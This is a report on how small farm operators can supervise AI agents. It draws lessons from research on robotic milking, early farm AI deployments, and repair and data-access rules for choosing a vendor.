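# How small farmers can supervise AI agents

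## Small farms, AI agents and what supervising them means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work toward a goal over many steps, taking actions such as sending an order or changing a setting. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read instructions in ordinary language and reply with text or computer commands. CGIAR, an international partnership of agricultural research centres, defines agents similarly and adds that they draw on a range of online tools and data. On a farm, an agent could sort sensor alerts, adjust feeding and watering, keep the accounts, order supplies or hire contractors, and a few agents already do some of this.

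The operator is the person who runs the farm and is responsible for what its machines and software do. Supervision, or oversight, means the operator can know what the agent does, judge whether it is right, and stop or correct it in time. A large company can assign this work to a team with its own technical staff, but on a small farm one person has to do it alongside jobs like feeding animals and mending fences.

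Few researchers have observed small farmers supervising AI agents. The evidence on what agents do on farms comes from news reports, developers' accounts of their own projects and a handful of short trials. The nearest evidence on supervision comes from dairy farms with milking robots, from livestock sensors, and from trials in which agents ran small businesses. It applies only partly to farmers supervising agents. For example, a milking robot does one job in much the same way every day, so a farmer can learn its quirks, but an agent may be given a new task and handle it in a way that nobody on the farm has seen before.

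### Timers, sensors and agents

The simplest automatic systems on a farm follow a fixed program. A timed feeder drops the same ration at 6 a.m. and 4 p.m., even if the weather changes or a cow is eating less than usual. The operator chose the times and amounts, so supervising the feeder mostly means checking that the feed reached the trough.

An alert is a message or list entry telling the operator that something may need attention. A sensor that raises alerts leaves the action to a person. The best-known example on dairy farms is part of the milking robot (automatic milking system), which milks cows without a person present. During milking, its sensors measure properties of the milk such as electrical conductivity, which can change when a cow has mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. The software then puts cows with suspicious readings on a list of alerts, and the farmer decides whether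 to check each cow and what to do about her.

An agent goes further, taking steps that nobody wrote down beforehand. If its goal is to cut feed costs without losing milk, it might read the yields from the milking robot, lower one group's ration, order a cheaper concentrate, and check a week later whether the yields have held up.

Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, compared three controllers on a simulated wheat crop over a 241-day season. The first was a fixed program that applied fertiliser and water at set stages of growth. The second was an agent that read the weather, soil moisture and nutrient levels each day, chose an action or none, and afterwards checked the action's effect. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in the simulator. The agent did about as well as the trained controller under the weather used in training, and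 clearly better when the researchers moved the crop to a different year, place and soil. It also used only a fraction of the fertiliser and water.

That ability to adapt makes an agent useful, but it also makes an agent harder to supervise than a feeder, because the operator cannot look up in a manual what it will do on a given day. Kaushik and colleagues name some features of farming that make supervision harder still: a season lasts for months, nobody can take fertiliser or water back out of the soil, and the yield shows only at harvest. Their agent has so far worked only in a simulator, not in a field, where sensors get dirty and pumps fail.

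A product's name is a poor guide to what kind of system it is. *AgroAskAI* (Cantonjos and Biswas, 2026) describes an "agentic" system for smallholders, the farmers who work small plots, many of them in poorer countries. Several programs work together to answer a question, with one fetching the weather forecast, another drafting the answer and another reviewing the draft. Nothing on the farm changes until a person acts on the answer. A practical test is what happens if the operator ignores the system for a week. An automatic feeder will have repeated the same routine. With an alert system, alerts will have piled up and any sick cow will have gone untreated. An agent will have changed things, and the operator will have to find out what.

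### What AI agents do on farms in late 2026

Most of the documented work is office work. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that Catalyst Farming, a partnership of four large UK farms, uses AI mainly to extract figures from many separate sources and collate them in one format. The farms hope that AI will one day serve as a virtual adviser on operational, financial and environmental decisions. For now they value it for managing data rather than making decisions, and even that is hard because their systems do not share data easily. Together the farms cover 7,500 hectares, an average of nearly 1,900 each. A small farm has less data to sort but also nobody to sort it, so the same use might suit it well, though Catalyst's experience does not show whether it would.

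Some US growers use AI to help with spraying. In The Packer's *Farmers Don’t Use AI for Answers*, one farmer uses it to double-check every spray application, including the rate, tank mix and nozzle choice. Another enters what she is spraying, the acreage and her tank size, and the AI works out what she needs to order, but she still does the ordering herself.

An AI agent helped Clive Bailye, an arable farmer in Staffordshire, England, beat the deadline for applying to the Sustainable Farming Incentive, a government scheme that pays farmers for environmental work (Case, 2026, *How an AI agent helped a farmer beat the SFI deadline*). On 22 September 2026, he was in a London café with one thing left to do on the application. Such an application goes beyond organising data, because the farmer has to stand by what it contains.

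In the clearest example of an agent in charge of something living, Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, looks after tomatoes. Martin DeVido, a software developer in Boise, Idaho, built the system and plants the seedlings. Semafor reported that the system then uses soil moisture readings, leaf temperature and a camera to decide how much to water. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the programme note for a talk by DeVido at an Anthropic event, describes a run of 100 days "with zero human intervention". This is a developer's account of his own project, presented at an event held by the model's maker, and it concerns one plant. It does show that an agent can use sensor readings to control a water valve for months, but one plant is not enough to tell whether it waters better than a cheap timer would.

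For smallholders, AI mostly gives advice. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system in Pakistan. Soil sensors measure moisture, acidity and nutrients, and a chatbot turns the readings and the weather forecast into advice sent by WhatsApp, as text or as a voice message for people who do not read easily. It also sends warnings unasked. One warning told a cotton grower that soil moisture had dropped to 30%, that no rain was due for five days, and that the crop needed water by the following evening. The farmer then had to water it. The pilot ran for 90 days on a commercial farm and a university farm, with five participants. They first had a dashboard of the readings, but had largely stopped looking at it by the second week. When the chatbot replaced the dashboard, they used the chatbot nearly every day. Five people on two farms are too few to say much about smallholders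 in general, but the contrast matters for supervision because farmers cannot oversee a system through a screen they do not open.

Similar advice services exist elsewhere. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes guidance in local languages on pests, weather, markets and government support, which farmers get through basic smartphones. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, where the problems were slow voice replies, weak speech recognition in less common languages, and the work of keeping the farming material up to date. Collis also told the Chinese reporter 钱 (2026), in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, that in some of the places where his team works, about 60% of farming people still use basic phones without apps. Farmers may also need money to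 act on the advice they get. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan maize farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that ruins maize, but who still has to pay for the remedy.

Vendors promise more than these cases show. In January 2026 a paid feature, AgNavigator's *Accelerating agricultural innovation in the agentic age* (2026), announced that agriculture was entering an age of agents; ten months later the same outlet published the report on Catalyst Farming and its data sorting. Sprigr's *AI agents built for farming and agriculture* promises an agent that sends purchase orders for seed, fertiliser, feed and chemicals and chases suppliers for confirmation. Today's models can write and send an order, but a buyer cannot learn from this promise how often the agent orders the wrong feed. Salesforce's *Rare puts crop-specific advice in each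 farmer’s pocket with agentic coaching* reports a "97% autonomous resolution rate" for an advice service for smallholders. A conversation can end without a human stepping in and still leave the farmer with bad advice, so the figure is a better measure of staff time saved than of whether the advice was right. Farmers seem to have noticed the gap between the promises and the evidence. At a UK conference covered in Farmers Guardian's *Artificial intelligence in farming*, one farmer reported real savings of time and money, but the participants conceded that the business case for AI remained hard to prove.

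### The person who has to supervise

The best picture of how small operators work with automatic systems comes from Bavaria, in southern Germany. *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023) covered 47 dairy farmers with milking robots. The median herd was 65 cows, about what one robot can handle. Of these farmers, 80% monitored the robot's udder-health lists almost entirely alone, and 76% also inspected the listed cows almost entirely alone. They spent a median of five minutes a day on the lists.

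A farmer who does this task alone may have a spouse or parent who could step in, but someone who has never read the lists is not much of a substitute. The sample also probably makes small farms in general look better than they are. All 47 had taken part in an earlier udder-health study, the manufacturers regularly serviced their robots, and the researchers advise caution in generalising. Farmers who never answer surveys may well look at the lists less.

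Judging by their size, these farms probably had no technician on staff, and farmers often depend on family for help with software. In Farm Futures' *Tech-savvy daughter brings AI tools to family farm*, a woman who brought AI to her family's business worries about 75-year-old farmers who have no relative like her. When her state introduced an online system for reporting water use, she helped people she had never met. Huyton writes in the opinion piece *AI* that many people in farming still take the letters to mean artificial insemination.

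Whether a farmer is a "non-expert" therefore depends on the subject. A dairy farmer is an expert on cows, especially her own. She knows which one always eats badly for two days after calving, and she often knows more about her herd than the agent, which has only sensor data. But she may be a beginner in software or in futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell a product at a fixed price on a later date. Her ability to supervise an agent therefore varies with the task. She can quickly spot an absurd feed ration but might not notice an absurd hedge against falling milk prices.

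Being a non-expert also affects the instructions a farmer gives. *As You Wish* (2026) collected roughly 50 example tasks from workers and managers on two farms that grow Asian vegetables such as bok choy and okra. The tasks were for a system that turns plain-language requests into plans for a field robot. The system accepted conditional instructions (if the soil is dry, do this; otherwise do that), but none of the farmers used them. They also tended to leave out a lot of detail, which made it harder to check that a plan did what they wanted. A farmhand would have filled the gaps from experience, but an agent fills them by guessing, and the operator may not realise that the instructions had gaps.

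Training can narrow the gap. GrainsWest's *Tech 2026* (2026) describes a four-week online course, begun in January, that teaches farmers to use Claude and ChatGPT to analyze data, automate routine work and write their own software. AgriNews' *Extension Notebook* (2026), a column from an agricultural advisory service, tells readers they don't need to become computer scientists to benefit from AI. That is fair, but supervising AI takes additional skills, most of which are also outside computer science.

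### Know, judge, intervene in time

Each of the three conditions in the definition of supervision can fail while the other two hold.

To supervise an agent, a farmer first has to know when something is wrong, and sensor data can miss even severe illness. A cow with acute mastitis from *E. coli* bacteria can become too ill to walk to the milking robot. The sensors then have no milk to measure, and the udder-health list shows nothing new about the sickest animal in the barn. Bausewein and colleagues use this example to argue that farmers must keep looking at the herd itself. The cow's owner would recognise the illness immediately and could call the vet within minutes, but only once somebody had walked through the barn and seen her. An agent that worked only from the same sensor data would also miss the illness, and so would an operator who relied on its daily summary.

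Judging is harder to see from outside, because the agent's results can look good. A research group at the University of Nebraska entered ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a farm management competition where experienced producers ran similar plots. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026) reports that the AI-managed plot came in the top third for yield but used irrigation water less efficiently than average. It was also not the most profitable, partly because of simple grain-marketing decisions that the AI did not make. Someone who looked only at the harvest would have been very pleased. The model struggled when it lacked current weather forecasts or irrigation costs, and the researchers, who were specialists with time for one plot, sometimes adjusted its advice because they knew things about the situation that it did not. A newer model would probably reason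 better about the same data, but it would still need the missing forecast, and a farmer who didn't know what normal water use was would still have no reason to object.

Farmers also need to notice an agent's errors in time to correct them. The subsidy window in which Bailye applied gave farmers less than six hours to claim a share of £233 million, according to FarmingUK's *Farm groups condemn 'race for the fastest click' after SFI26 closure* (2026). If an agent had entered the wrong field in such an application and the farmer had noticed the next morning, he would have judged the error correctly, but only after the window had closed. The system tending DeVido's tomato crashed on day 30. He had built in a "guardian daemon", a separate background program for fail-safe recovery, so the design did not depend on a person being awake and nearby. On a farm without such a program, a crash at ten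 in the evening may last until the morning round. That would do little harm to a tomato in mild weather, but it would be much worse for calves on an automatic milk feeder.

An invented example farm makes it easier to work through such problems in numbers. It is a family dairy farm with one milking robot, one full-time operator and a herd of 65 cows, which matches the Bavarian median. In the example, the operator adds an AI agent that takes 40 actions a day, most of them small, such as changing a ration by a few hundred grams, filing an invoice or messaging the feed merchant. Checking each action for only 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, four times as long as the Bavarian farmers spent on their udder-health lists. In 30 seconds, the operator could read that the agent had changed a cow's ration, but would hardly have time to go and look at the cow.

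## How robotic milking changed the farmer's work

Milking robots have been on sale since 1992, and for much of that time researchers have asked farmers what it is like to be responsible for a machine that works through the night. Knowing what the robot does and what work remains for the farmer helps show which of these findings also apply to AI agents.

### From the cow's entry to the farmer's screen

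*Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems* (Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup, 2016) describes how a robot milks a cow. Concentrate, an energy-rich feed, draws her into the milking stall. The robot cleans her teats, attaches the cups, milks each quarter of the udder separately, removes the cups and sprays the teats with disinfectant. Because it removes each cup separately, the robot is less likely to overmilk a quarter, according to University of Minnesota Extension. The robot also keeps a treated cow's milk out of the tank, but only if somebody has entered her number in the computer.

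Each visit adds to the data on the farmer's screen. Depending on the robot and the other sensors in the barn, the farmer can look up each cow's milk yield and activity, how much concentrate she has eaten, whether she seems to be in heat, and a forecast of the herd's production (Stræte, Vik and Hansen, *The Social Robot*, 2017). The software also lists cows that need attention. According to de Koning's *Automatic milking*, the farmer checks these lists two or three times a day, looks at the cows on them, and fetches any cow that has gone too long without milking. If the robot develops a serious fault, it rings the farmer's phone. Farmers call this an alarm, and it is more urgent than most health alerts because milking may have stopped.

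If all 65 cows on the example farm were in milk and each visited two or three times a day, the robot would do 130 to 195 milkings a day, or one every 7 to 11 minutes around the clock. A three-hour stoppage would leave it 16 to 24 milkings behind, with little spare time to catch up.

Lundström (2022), in *Care in digital farming*, uses a scheme that sorts farm technology into tools that supply raw data, devices that give advice, and systems that act on their own. She puts milking robots in the second group. This fits the farmer's side of the work, because the robot milks cows with nobody present but the farmer still decides whether to call the vet, change a ration or sell a cow. An AI agent that changes rations or pays invoices belongs in the third group. Robot owners therefore have long experience of being responsible for a machine that works unattended, but much less experience of being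 responsible for decisions made without them.

### What happened to the working day

Most farmers buy a robot to have a freer day. On 12 of the 26 Norwegian farms that Stræte and colleagues studied, farmers gave flexibility as a reason. On seven, they wanted to escape milking and its physical strain, and on six, they thought robots were the future and did not want to fall behind. Nobody mentioned profit. Many got what they wanted. One father could now come in at two in the afternoon, when his children got home from school, and help with their homework.

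The evidence on hours is mixed. De Koning, whose figures end around 2003, put the average saving at about 10% of all labour on the farm, but he also cited a survey of 107 farms in four countries that found about 20%. In *Automatisch melken en gezondheid ondernemer* (2007), van Dooren, Oude Vrielink and colleagues reported that Dutch farmers said they saved three hours of a ten-hour day, a figure the researchers thought was probably too high. The Norwegians generally spent as long in the cowshed as before, about six hours a day on average, but they were producing far more milk. Milk quotas had grown by 79% on average in the wider group of 36 farms with new or renovated cowsheds, which included these 26. So the robot probably saved labour per litre, and the farmers used the savings to keep more cows.

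Some of the saved time also goes into looking after the technology. For *Smart farming technologies and changes to farm work*, Nettle and Ingram (2025) interviewed 17 farmers in the UK and Australia who used robots, sensors, satellite guidance and similar tools. Setting up systems and handling data commonly cancelled out the hours saved elsewhere. One crop farmer went from spending no time on technology to spending 15% of his working time on it. A farmer with a milking robot described constantly checking the records for mastitis and sick cows, "because you don't see them all the time".

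A person who milks cows in a parlour, the room where people attach the cups by hand, sees and touches every udder twice a day. With a robot, the farmer has to inspect the cows as a separate job. Lundström and Lindblom (2021), in *Care in dairy farming with automatic milking systems*, asked Swedish owners about the "stockperson's eye", the ability to see that something is wrong with a cow. Almost 70% of those who had used both systems said they needed it more with a robot. One farmer said that the robot system works well "if you want to be half a day too late", since sick cows stop visiting it.

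Farmers differ widely in how much they use the data they get. In Norway, 12 of the 26 farmers used only the most necessary parts, and one admitted that he had learned just the minimum. About half of the Swedish owners wanted more help with using their data. Stræte and colleagues suggest that because flexibility was the main reason for buying the robot, farmers who have gained that flexibility see little reason to study the data further.

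### Stress, alarms and being on call

In the fullest study of how robots affect the farmer, Karttunen and colleagues sent an anonymous online survey to every Finnish dairy farm that had a milking robot in 2014. They got 228 usable answers, a response rate of 25.2%, all from farmers who had also worked with conventional milking. About two-thirds had a single milking stall, and these farmers kept 61 cows on average, which is close to the example farm.

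The robot had reduced physical strain for 98.2% of the farmers, and 94.3% thought it had lowered the risk of injury. Mental stress had fallen for 47.8%, stayed about the same for 19.7% and risen for 31.6%. Most said the robot had relieved them of monotonous, hurried work, but 93.4% named at least one thing about robotic milking that caused them stress.

| Source of stress | Some stress | A lot of stress |
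|---|---|---|
| Alarms at night | 51.3% | 20.2% |
| Trusting relief workers or hired labour with the robot | 51.8% | 15.8% |
| Round-the-clock standby | 42.1% | 9.6% |
| Depending on hired maintenance | 32.9% | 7.9% |
| No clear end to the working day | 29.8% | 8.8% |
| Trusting family members' skills with the robot | 32.9% | 3.1% |
| Trusting the robot to keep working | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Alarms during waking hours | 26.3% | 0.9% |
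| Trusting one's own skills | 16.2% | 1.3% |
| Working with the computer | 12.3% | 0.4% |

Night alarms caused stress for 71.5% of the farmers, although 87.3% had few or none in a month. De Koning had earlier reported that failures that set off an alarm typically occurred about once every two weeks, or 26 times a year. If these were spread evenly around the clock, only eight or nine a year would fall within an eight-hour night, but the farmer would have to keep the phone by the bed every night. Daytime alarms bothered only about a quarter of the Finnish farmers, so much of the burden seems to come from having to be reachable at night.

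Being on call around the clock caused stress for 51.7%. A Swedish farmer complained to Lundström and Lindblom that if he went to the cinema, he might switch his phone back on to find he had been missing calls for an hour. Another family took its holidays in the United States, where the time difference meant that night alarms came in the evening. They solved many problems over the internet but needed somebody at home for the rest.

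Leaving the robot to relief workers or hired labour was nearly as stressful as the night alarms. It caused stress for 67.6% of the Finns, even though Finland makes relief unusually easy to get. By law, a farmer with at least six dairy cows could take 26 days of holiday in 2016 while a relief worker looked after the animals free of charge. Most farms gave these workers spoken guidance and comprehensive written instructions, but 18.9% had little or nothing in writing. Some Norwegian farmers found substitutes harder to get after they bought a robot, and one described the many phone calls that followed when the substitute did not know the machine. An Australian farm in Nettle and Ingram's study depended on two people, whose employee understood the basics of the robot and had the technician's phone number.

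The Swedish results are similar but somewhat milder. Among the owners in Lundström and Lindblom's survey who had used both systems, mental stress had risen, fallen and stayed the same for about a third each. Of all 188 owners, 68% felt at least some stress about breakdowns and 50% about night alarms, but only about 10% felt significant stress from being responsible for the robot all the time. More than 95% enjoyed their work. Lunner-Kolstrup and colleagues (2018), in *Farm operators' experiences of advanced technology and automation in Swedish agriculture*, interviewed ten people on four well-equipped farms and found no consistent mental strain. On the dairy farms, the hardest parts were broken sleep and work that no longer had a natural beginning and end.

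In the Finnish survey, 93% of the farmers had no plan to change brand or go back to conventional milking. Robot importers had forwarded the invitations to their own customers, so the survey probably missed farmers who had already got rid of their robots. The figure therefore shows how many current owners meant to stay, and doesn't measure satisfaction among everyone who bought a robot. Three-quarters of those invited did not answer. Karttunen and colleagues say this could have skewed the results in either direction, since unhappy farmers may find it harder to respond and happy ones may be keener to. Lundström and Lindblom, who recruited through manufacturers' newsletters and a Facebook group, say that people who have made a large investment may dwell on its advantages.

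These averages probably understate how heavy the standby would be for somebody who works alone, as on the example farm. On about 90% of the Finnish farms, two to four people helped with the animals every day, and 83% of the Swedish farms had at least one employee. A single operator has nobody to take every other night. Only 2.6% of the Finnish farmers, about six people, were thinking of replacing the robot with a parlour, but one of the reasons they gave was that constant standby had been too much for one person.

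### Learning the robot, and giving it up

Farmers find a new milking robot most stressful at the start. Van Dooren and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study of eight farms, which found that farmers' mental strain had risen about six weeks after the switch. In their own study, they questioned 15 farmers before the robot arrived and again, in most cases, at least six months afterwards. By then most measures of mental strain had improved, although the farmers worried slightly more than before. A separate group of 15 farmers, who had used robots for more than two years, worried less and slept better.

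The strain does not necessarily wear off within two years. The experienced farmers were different people, and all of them had kept their robots, so those who had slept worst may already have given up. The Finnish survey found the opposite pattern. Among farmers who had installed their robot that year, 71.4% said it had reduced their stress, compared with 45.5% of those who had owned one for longer. Newer robots may have been better, or the relief of not having to milk may have been fresh. Only a study that followed the same farmers for several years could show whether the strain eases with time. On the business side, Lundström and Lindblom cite Norwegian research in which robot farms became more revenue-efficient than conventional ones after a transition of about four years.

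Much of what farmers learn in that time is particular to their own machine and barn. During one of Lundström and Lindblom's visits, a farmer broke off because she could hear that the robot had a problem, though she said her husband could not pick out the sound. Another decided on his own to wash the outside of the teat cups with detergent as well as hot water, and reported no new cases of mastitis. The farmers in Nettle and Ingram's study all described themselves as self-taught. In each group of Dutch farmers who had owned a robot or were about to, at most 7% had prepared by working alongside a colleague who already had one.

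De Koning estimated that 5 to 10% of early owners went back to conventional milking. Van Dooren and colleagues interviewed 15 farmers who had done so to find out why. Mental strain came up 11 times, animal health six times, costs five times and breakdowns three times. Many had expected less work and a more flexible day, but ended up dealing with faults and fetching cows. Some of these robots were early models, and suppliers have since made robots more reliable, though somebody still has to be on call.

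The farmers who had given up their robots scored higher than the others for conscientiousness, a trait that covers discipline and working hard toward a goal, on a standard personality test. The groups were small and the researchers saw no clear differences in personality overall, so this result may be due to chance. It still counts against the idea that these farmers failed because they were careless. One possible explanation is that conscientious people may find it harder to leave a machine alone.

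Farmers may also give up robotic milking years after adopting it. Farmers Journal's *Reversing the robot trend in Dumfries* describes a Scottish couple with 100 cows who took out their robots after more than six years, and one of the Swedish farmers went back after about seven. Costs can also rise as the robots age. In a US university survey with just over 50 complete responses, reported in The Bullvine's *Here's the cash flow math the dealer didn't show you*, average repair and maintenance costs rose from around $5,000 to about $10,000 per robot per year. Some owners with much higher bills wrote that they were returning to conventional milking or leaving dairying. A survey taken in the second year would have counted all these farmers as continuing users.

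### What carries over to AI agents

Robots freed farmers from milking but gave them lists that take time to check, and an agent's actions will take time to review too. A robot's lists look the same every morning, so farmers learn to read them quickly. An agent on the example farm might change a ration, query an invoice and message a contractor before lunch, and each of these needs a different kind of check. Reviewing its 40 actions would take 20 minutes a day, and that time may shrink less with practice because the actions vary. An operator who buys an agent to save an hour a day should subtract the checking time from that hour.

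Looking at the animals matters just as much when a farmer uses an AI agent. A more capable agent might notice that a sick cow has not come to the robot and send a message sooner. That would help, but somebody would still have to go and find out what was wrong with her. Direct checks matter in the office too, where the operator can compare the agent's summary with the bank balance and the level in the feed bin.

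Finding a substitute will probably be harder with an agent than with a robot. A relief worker who has used the same brand of robot on another farm already knows most of what she needs. But if she had used the same agent elsewhere, she still would not know which suppliers this farm's agent may write to, or what the operator told it last week. She could ask the agent in ordinary language, which may help a good deal, but she would then be relying on the system she is supposed to check. Written instructions, like those some Finnish farms prepared for their relief workers, would be a better guide. A page could cover what the agent is allowed to do, how to stop it and how to do the work by hand.

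Standby could be less of a burden with agents than with milking robots. Cows need milking every day, so a fault in the robot cannot wait until morning, but most bookkeeping can. If the operator of the example farm let the agent handle invoices and orders only between seven in the morning and six in the evening, no fault in that work would need to wake anybody. If the same agent controlled the barn's ventilation or the calves' milk, the operator would have to be on call at night again. The need for standby depends much more on whether the work can wait than on whether a robot or an agent does it, so a single operator has good reason to start with work that can wait.

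Robot owners also learn from experience, but this benefit carries over least to AI agents. A robot's faults recur and are easy to count, so a farmer learns their sound and a technician has usually seen them before. University of Minnesota Extension cites a European study in which robots brushed all four teats in only 67% of cleanings, compared with over 95% on the best farm. An operator who spent an hour beside the robot on the example farm would see five to eight milkings and could check this for herself. No single figure like this covers an agent that orders feed one day and fills in a grant application the next. Two good years of feed orders would be little evidence that it can handle the application, and the vendor may have changed the underlying model in the meantime. An operator can recover some of this benefit by giving the agent a few tasks that repeat, such as matching delivery notes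 to invoices every Friday, so that she can learn to recognize its mistakes.

Robot owners can also take some comfort when no alarm comes through on their phones, because the failures they worry about most are breakdowns, which usually set one off. An AI agent can keep working after a mistake. If it orders the wrong mineral mix, the supplier confirms the order, the invoice matches and no alarm goes off. The operator finds out when she opens the bag, or later if she doesn't read the label.

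Trying an agent is much easier than trying a robot. A robot often comes with a new or rebuilt cowshed, and a farmer who has made that investment has strong reasons to persevere. A farmer trying an agent can write down how much time she expects to save, use it for one task for a month, and compare. Van Dooren and colleagues recommended that robot buyers first state their expectations and spend time with a colleague who already had a robot. Few farmers yet have a neighbour with an agent, but those who do could ask to spend a morning watching the neighbour review what the agent did the day before.

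## Choosing a vendor and staying able to leave

Trying an AI agent for a month is low-risk only if the operator can stop using it afterwards. Vendor dependence means that a farm cannot run, repair or replace a system without the company that sold it. Every farm accepts some dependence, because no family farm builds its own milking robot or AI model. Too much weakens supervision, because an operator may know exactly what her agent gets wrong and still have to wait for the vendor to correct it. If she cannot leave, the vendor has little reason to hurry.

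Researchers have not yet followed farms as they switch AI agents, so the evidence comes from court documents about tractors and from farmers with milking robots. It probably overstates how hard it is to leave an agent, because an agent isn't built into the barn as a milking robot is.

### How dependence builds up

Much of a farmer's dependence on a milking robot comes from changing the farm to suit it. Karttunen and colleagues note that one robot serves one or two milking stalls, depending on the brand, so the brand affects the barn's layout. Farmers then enlarge the herd to cover the cost. When Stræte and colleagues wrote, most Norwegian farmers who bought a robot were planning for 45 to 60 cows, roughly twice the national average of 26. One farmer they interviewed put bricks under a cow's hind legs so that the robot could get under her udder, but had to cull her. Another farm had its calves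 born in autumn, which left time off in summer, until the farmers found that the robot needed a steady flow of cows all year.

These changes tie a farm to robotic milking in general more than to one brand. But a farmer who wants to change brands has few to choose from (Finland had three in 2014), and she has usually spent money she cannot get back, which economists call a sunk cost. That money shouldn't affect her decision, since it is gone whether she leaves or stays, but the loan repayments continue, and few people like to write off a machine they persuaded a bank to finance.

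The brand also influences how farmers look for disease. In 2021, researchers at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences surveyed 246 dairy farmers with milking robots, nearly all made by Lely or DeLaval. The survey described three cows with mastitis and asked how the farmer would most likely first notice each one. The odds that a farmer would rely on the robot's own mastitis warning were 6.5 times as high with Lely as with DeLaval. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) That figure adjusts for the number of robots and for an optional sensor that counts cells in the milk, a sign of infection. Farmers with the sensor relied more on warnings about abnormal milk and less on the national herd-recording scheme's monthly test milkings. Brand made no clear difference to how often farmers expected to spot the cow themselves in the barn.

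The researchers think the differences reflect how each company's software presents information. The farmers answered questions about imagined cows, so the survey cannot show which brand finds more sick ones. Lely farms also had the cell-count sensor about twice as often, which makes it hard to separate the sensor's influence from the software's. The interviews, all with DeLaval owners, suggest why the software matters so much. Farmers generally kept the settings from installation. One explained that he had them "because they were there from the beginning", so the vendor's designers had in effect chosen what he looked at each morning.

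An operator who changes brands therefore has to relearn how to find a sick cow as well as which buttons to press. An agent could shape how operators look for problems even more, because it chooses what to put in its daily summary and may leave out a reading altogether. Before buying, an operator can ask to see the summaries the agent produced for a similar farm during an ordinary week, alongside the records it worked from.

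### Who can repair it, and how soon

The best-documented fight over farm repairs is about John Deere tractors. Their manufacturer, Deere & Company, makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US competition authority) and five states sued Deere. The FTC said Deere gave the full tools only to its authorised dealers, which caused delays and raised farmers' costs. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services it does not directly provide (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

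The two sides settled on 8 July 2026, without Deere admitting the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to its dealers', on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. The tools must let them read and clear fault codes, reprogram electronic parts, and search the technical manuals with any AI-enhanced search that dealers get. Once more than half of US dealer locations have a new repair tool, Deere must offer it to owners too. Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, the settlement needs final court approval to take effect, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

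Farmers had also brought a class action, which Deere agreed in April to settle for $99 million. The settlement covers more than 200,000 people, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to file claims, and the court will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027. The payments would return between 26% and 53% of what farmers were overcharged, according to a court document cited in a news report that Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) quotes. One former lead plaintiff, a Missouri farmer, has objected that this is too little.

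Both settlements cover only Deere's equipment in the United States, so they give the owner of a milking robot no rights. But the FTC order is a useful model for a contract. A buyer can ask for the same diagnostic tools as the dealer, including future ones, and for the price in writing. A general assurance protects the buyer much less. John Deere (2022) stated in a fact sheet that expansive repair offerings were already available "without legislative mandates". But 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that under Deere's earlier voluntary agreements with farm groups, the tools were often missing, weaker than the dealers' or unreasonably expensive, and farmers had little means of enforcing the agreements.

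Even the vendor may be unable to repair every part. Deere needs approval from another manufacturer, identified in the public order only as "Company A", before it can release some tools for that company's engines. Deere also lists several forage harvesters with Liebherr controllers that owners cannot reprogram with Deere's self-repair software. A company that sells a farm agent usually also depends on another company, because it has built the agent on a large AI company's model. The vendor can change the agent's instructions and connections, but it cannot repair the model or promise that the AI company will keep offering it. The operator should find out whose model it is and what the vendor will do when that model is withdrawn.

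Repairing an agent mostly means correcting an instruction, cutting off its access to an account, or undoing something it has done. The operator should be able to do all three herself, and should try each during the trial month. If only the vendor's support desk can revoke the agent's access to the feed merchant, she can't stop a bad order on a Sunday when the desk is closed.

Fast help matters most where animals depend on the system. A contract may promise a "response" within four hours, but that can mean a phone call, with the technician arriving the next day. On the example farm, the robot would miss 43 to 65 milkings in an eight-hour stoppage. The operator should therefore ask how long it takes to get the system working again, including at night and on weekends, and phone two nearby customers to ask how long they waited last time. This is necessary even if the farmer has the right to repair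 the system, because a farmer working alone may have neither the time nor the skill to do so. Deere's self-repair service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, according to a Wired article that Tsai quotes.

### Who holds the data, and how it leaves

Many vendors assure farmers that they own their data, but this helps little if the only way to take it away is to print 65 cow histories. The operator should ask what she can export, in what format, how often and at what price, and how long the vendor keeps a copy after she leaves. She should ask for a file that opens in an ordinary spreadsheet, and export one during the trial to check that it includes dates, units and cow numbers, since the next system can't use yields without cow numbers.

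Stræte and colleagues note that robot suppliers hold the data and turn it into the information farmers see. But Norwegian farmers can transfer data from their robots to the national herd-recording system, which gives them a second history outside the vendor's software. In Sweden, some of the farmers interviewed thought the robot gave them so much information that they didn't need to belong to the recording scheme. One described leaving it as a way to pay for a cell-count sensor. The sensor might well help him find mastitis sooner, but leaving the scheme would mean that more of his herd's history was held by a single company. The farmers said many vets were used to the scheme's figures and rarely asked for the robot's.

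The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers connected products, including milking robots and tractors that send out data about their use. The user of such a machine can get the data it generates, free of charge and in a common machine-readable format, and can have the company pass it to another firm. Manufacturers must also design models placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that the user can access the data easily and, where possible, directly.

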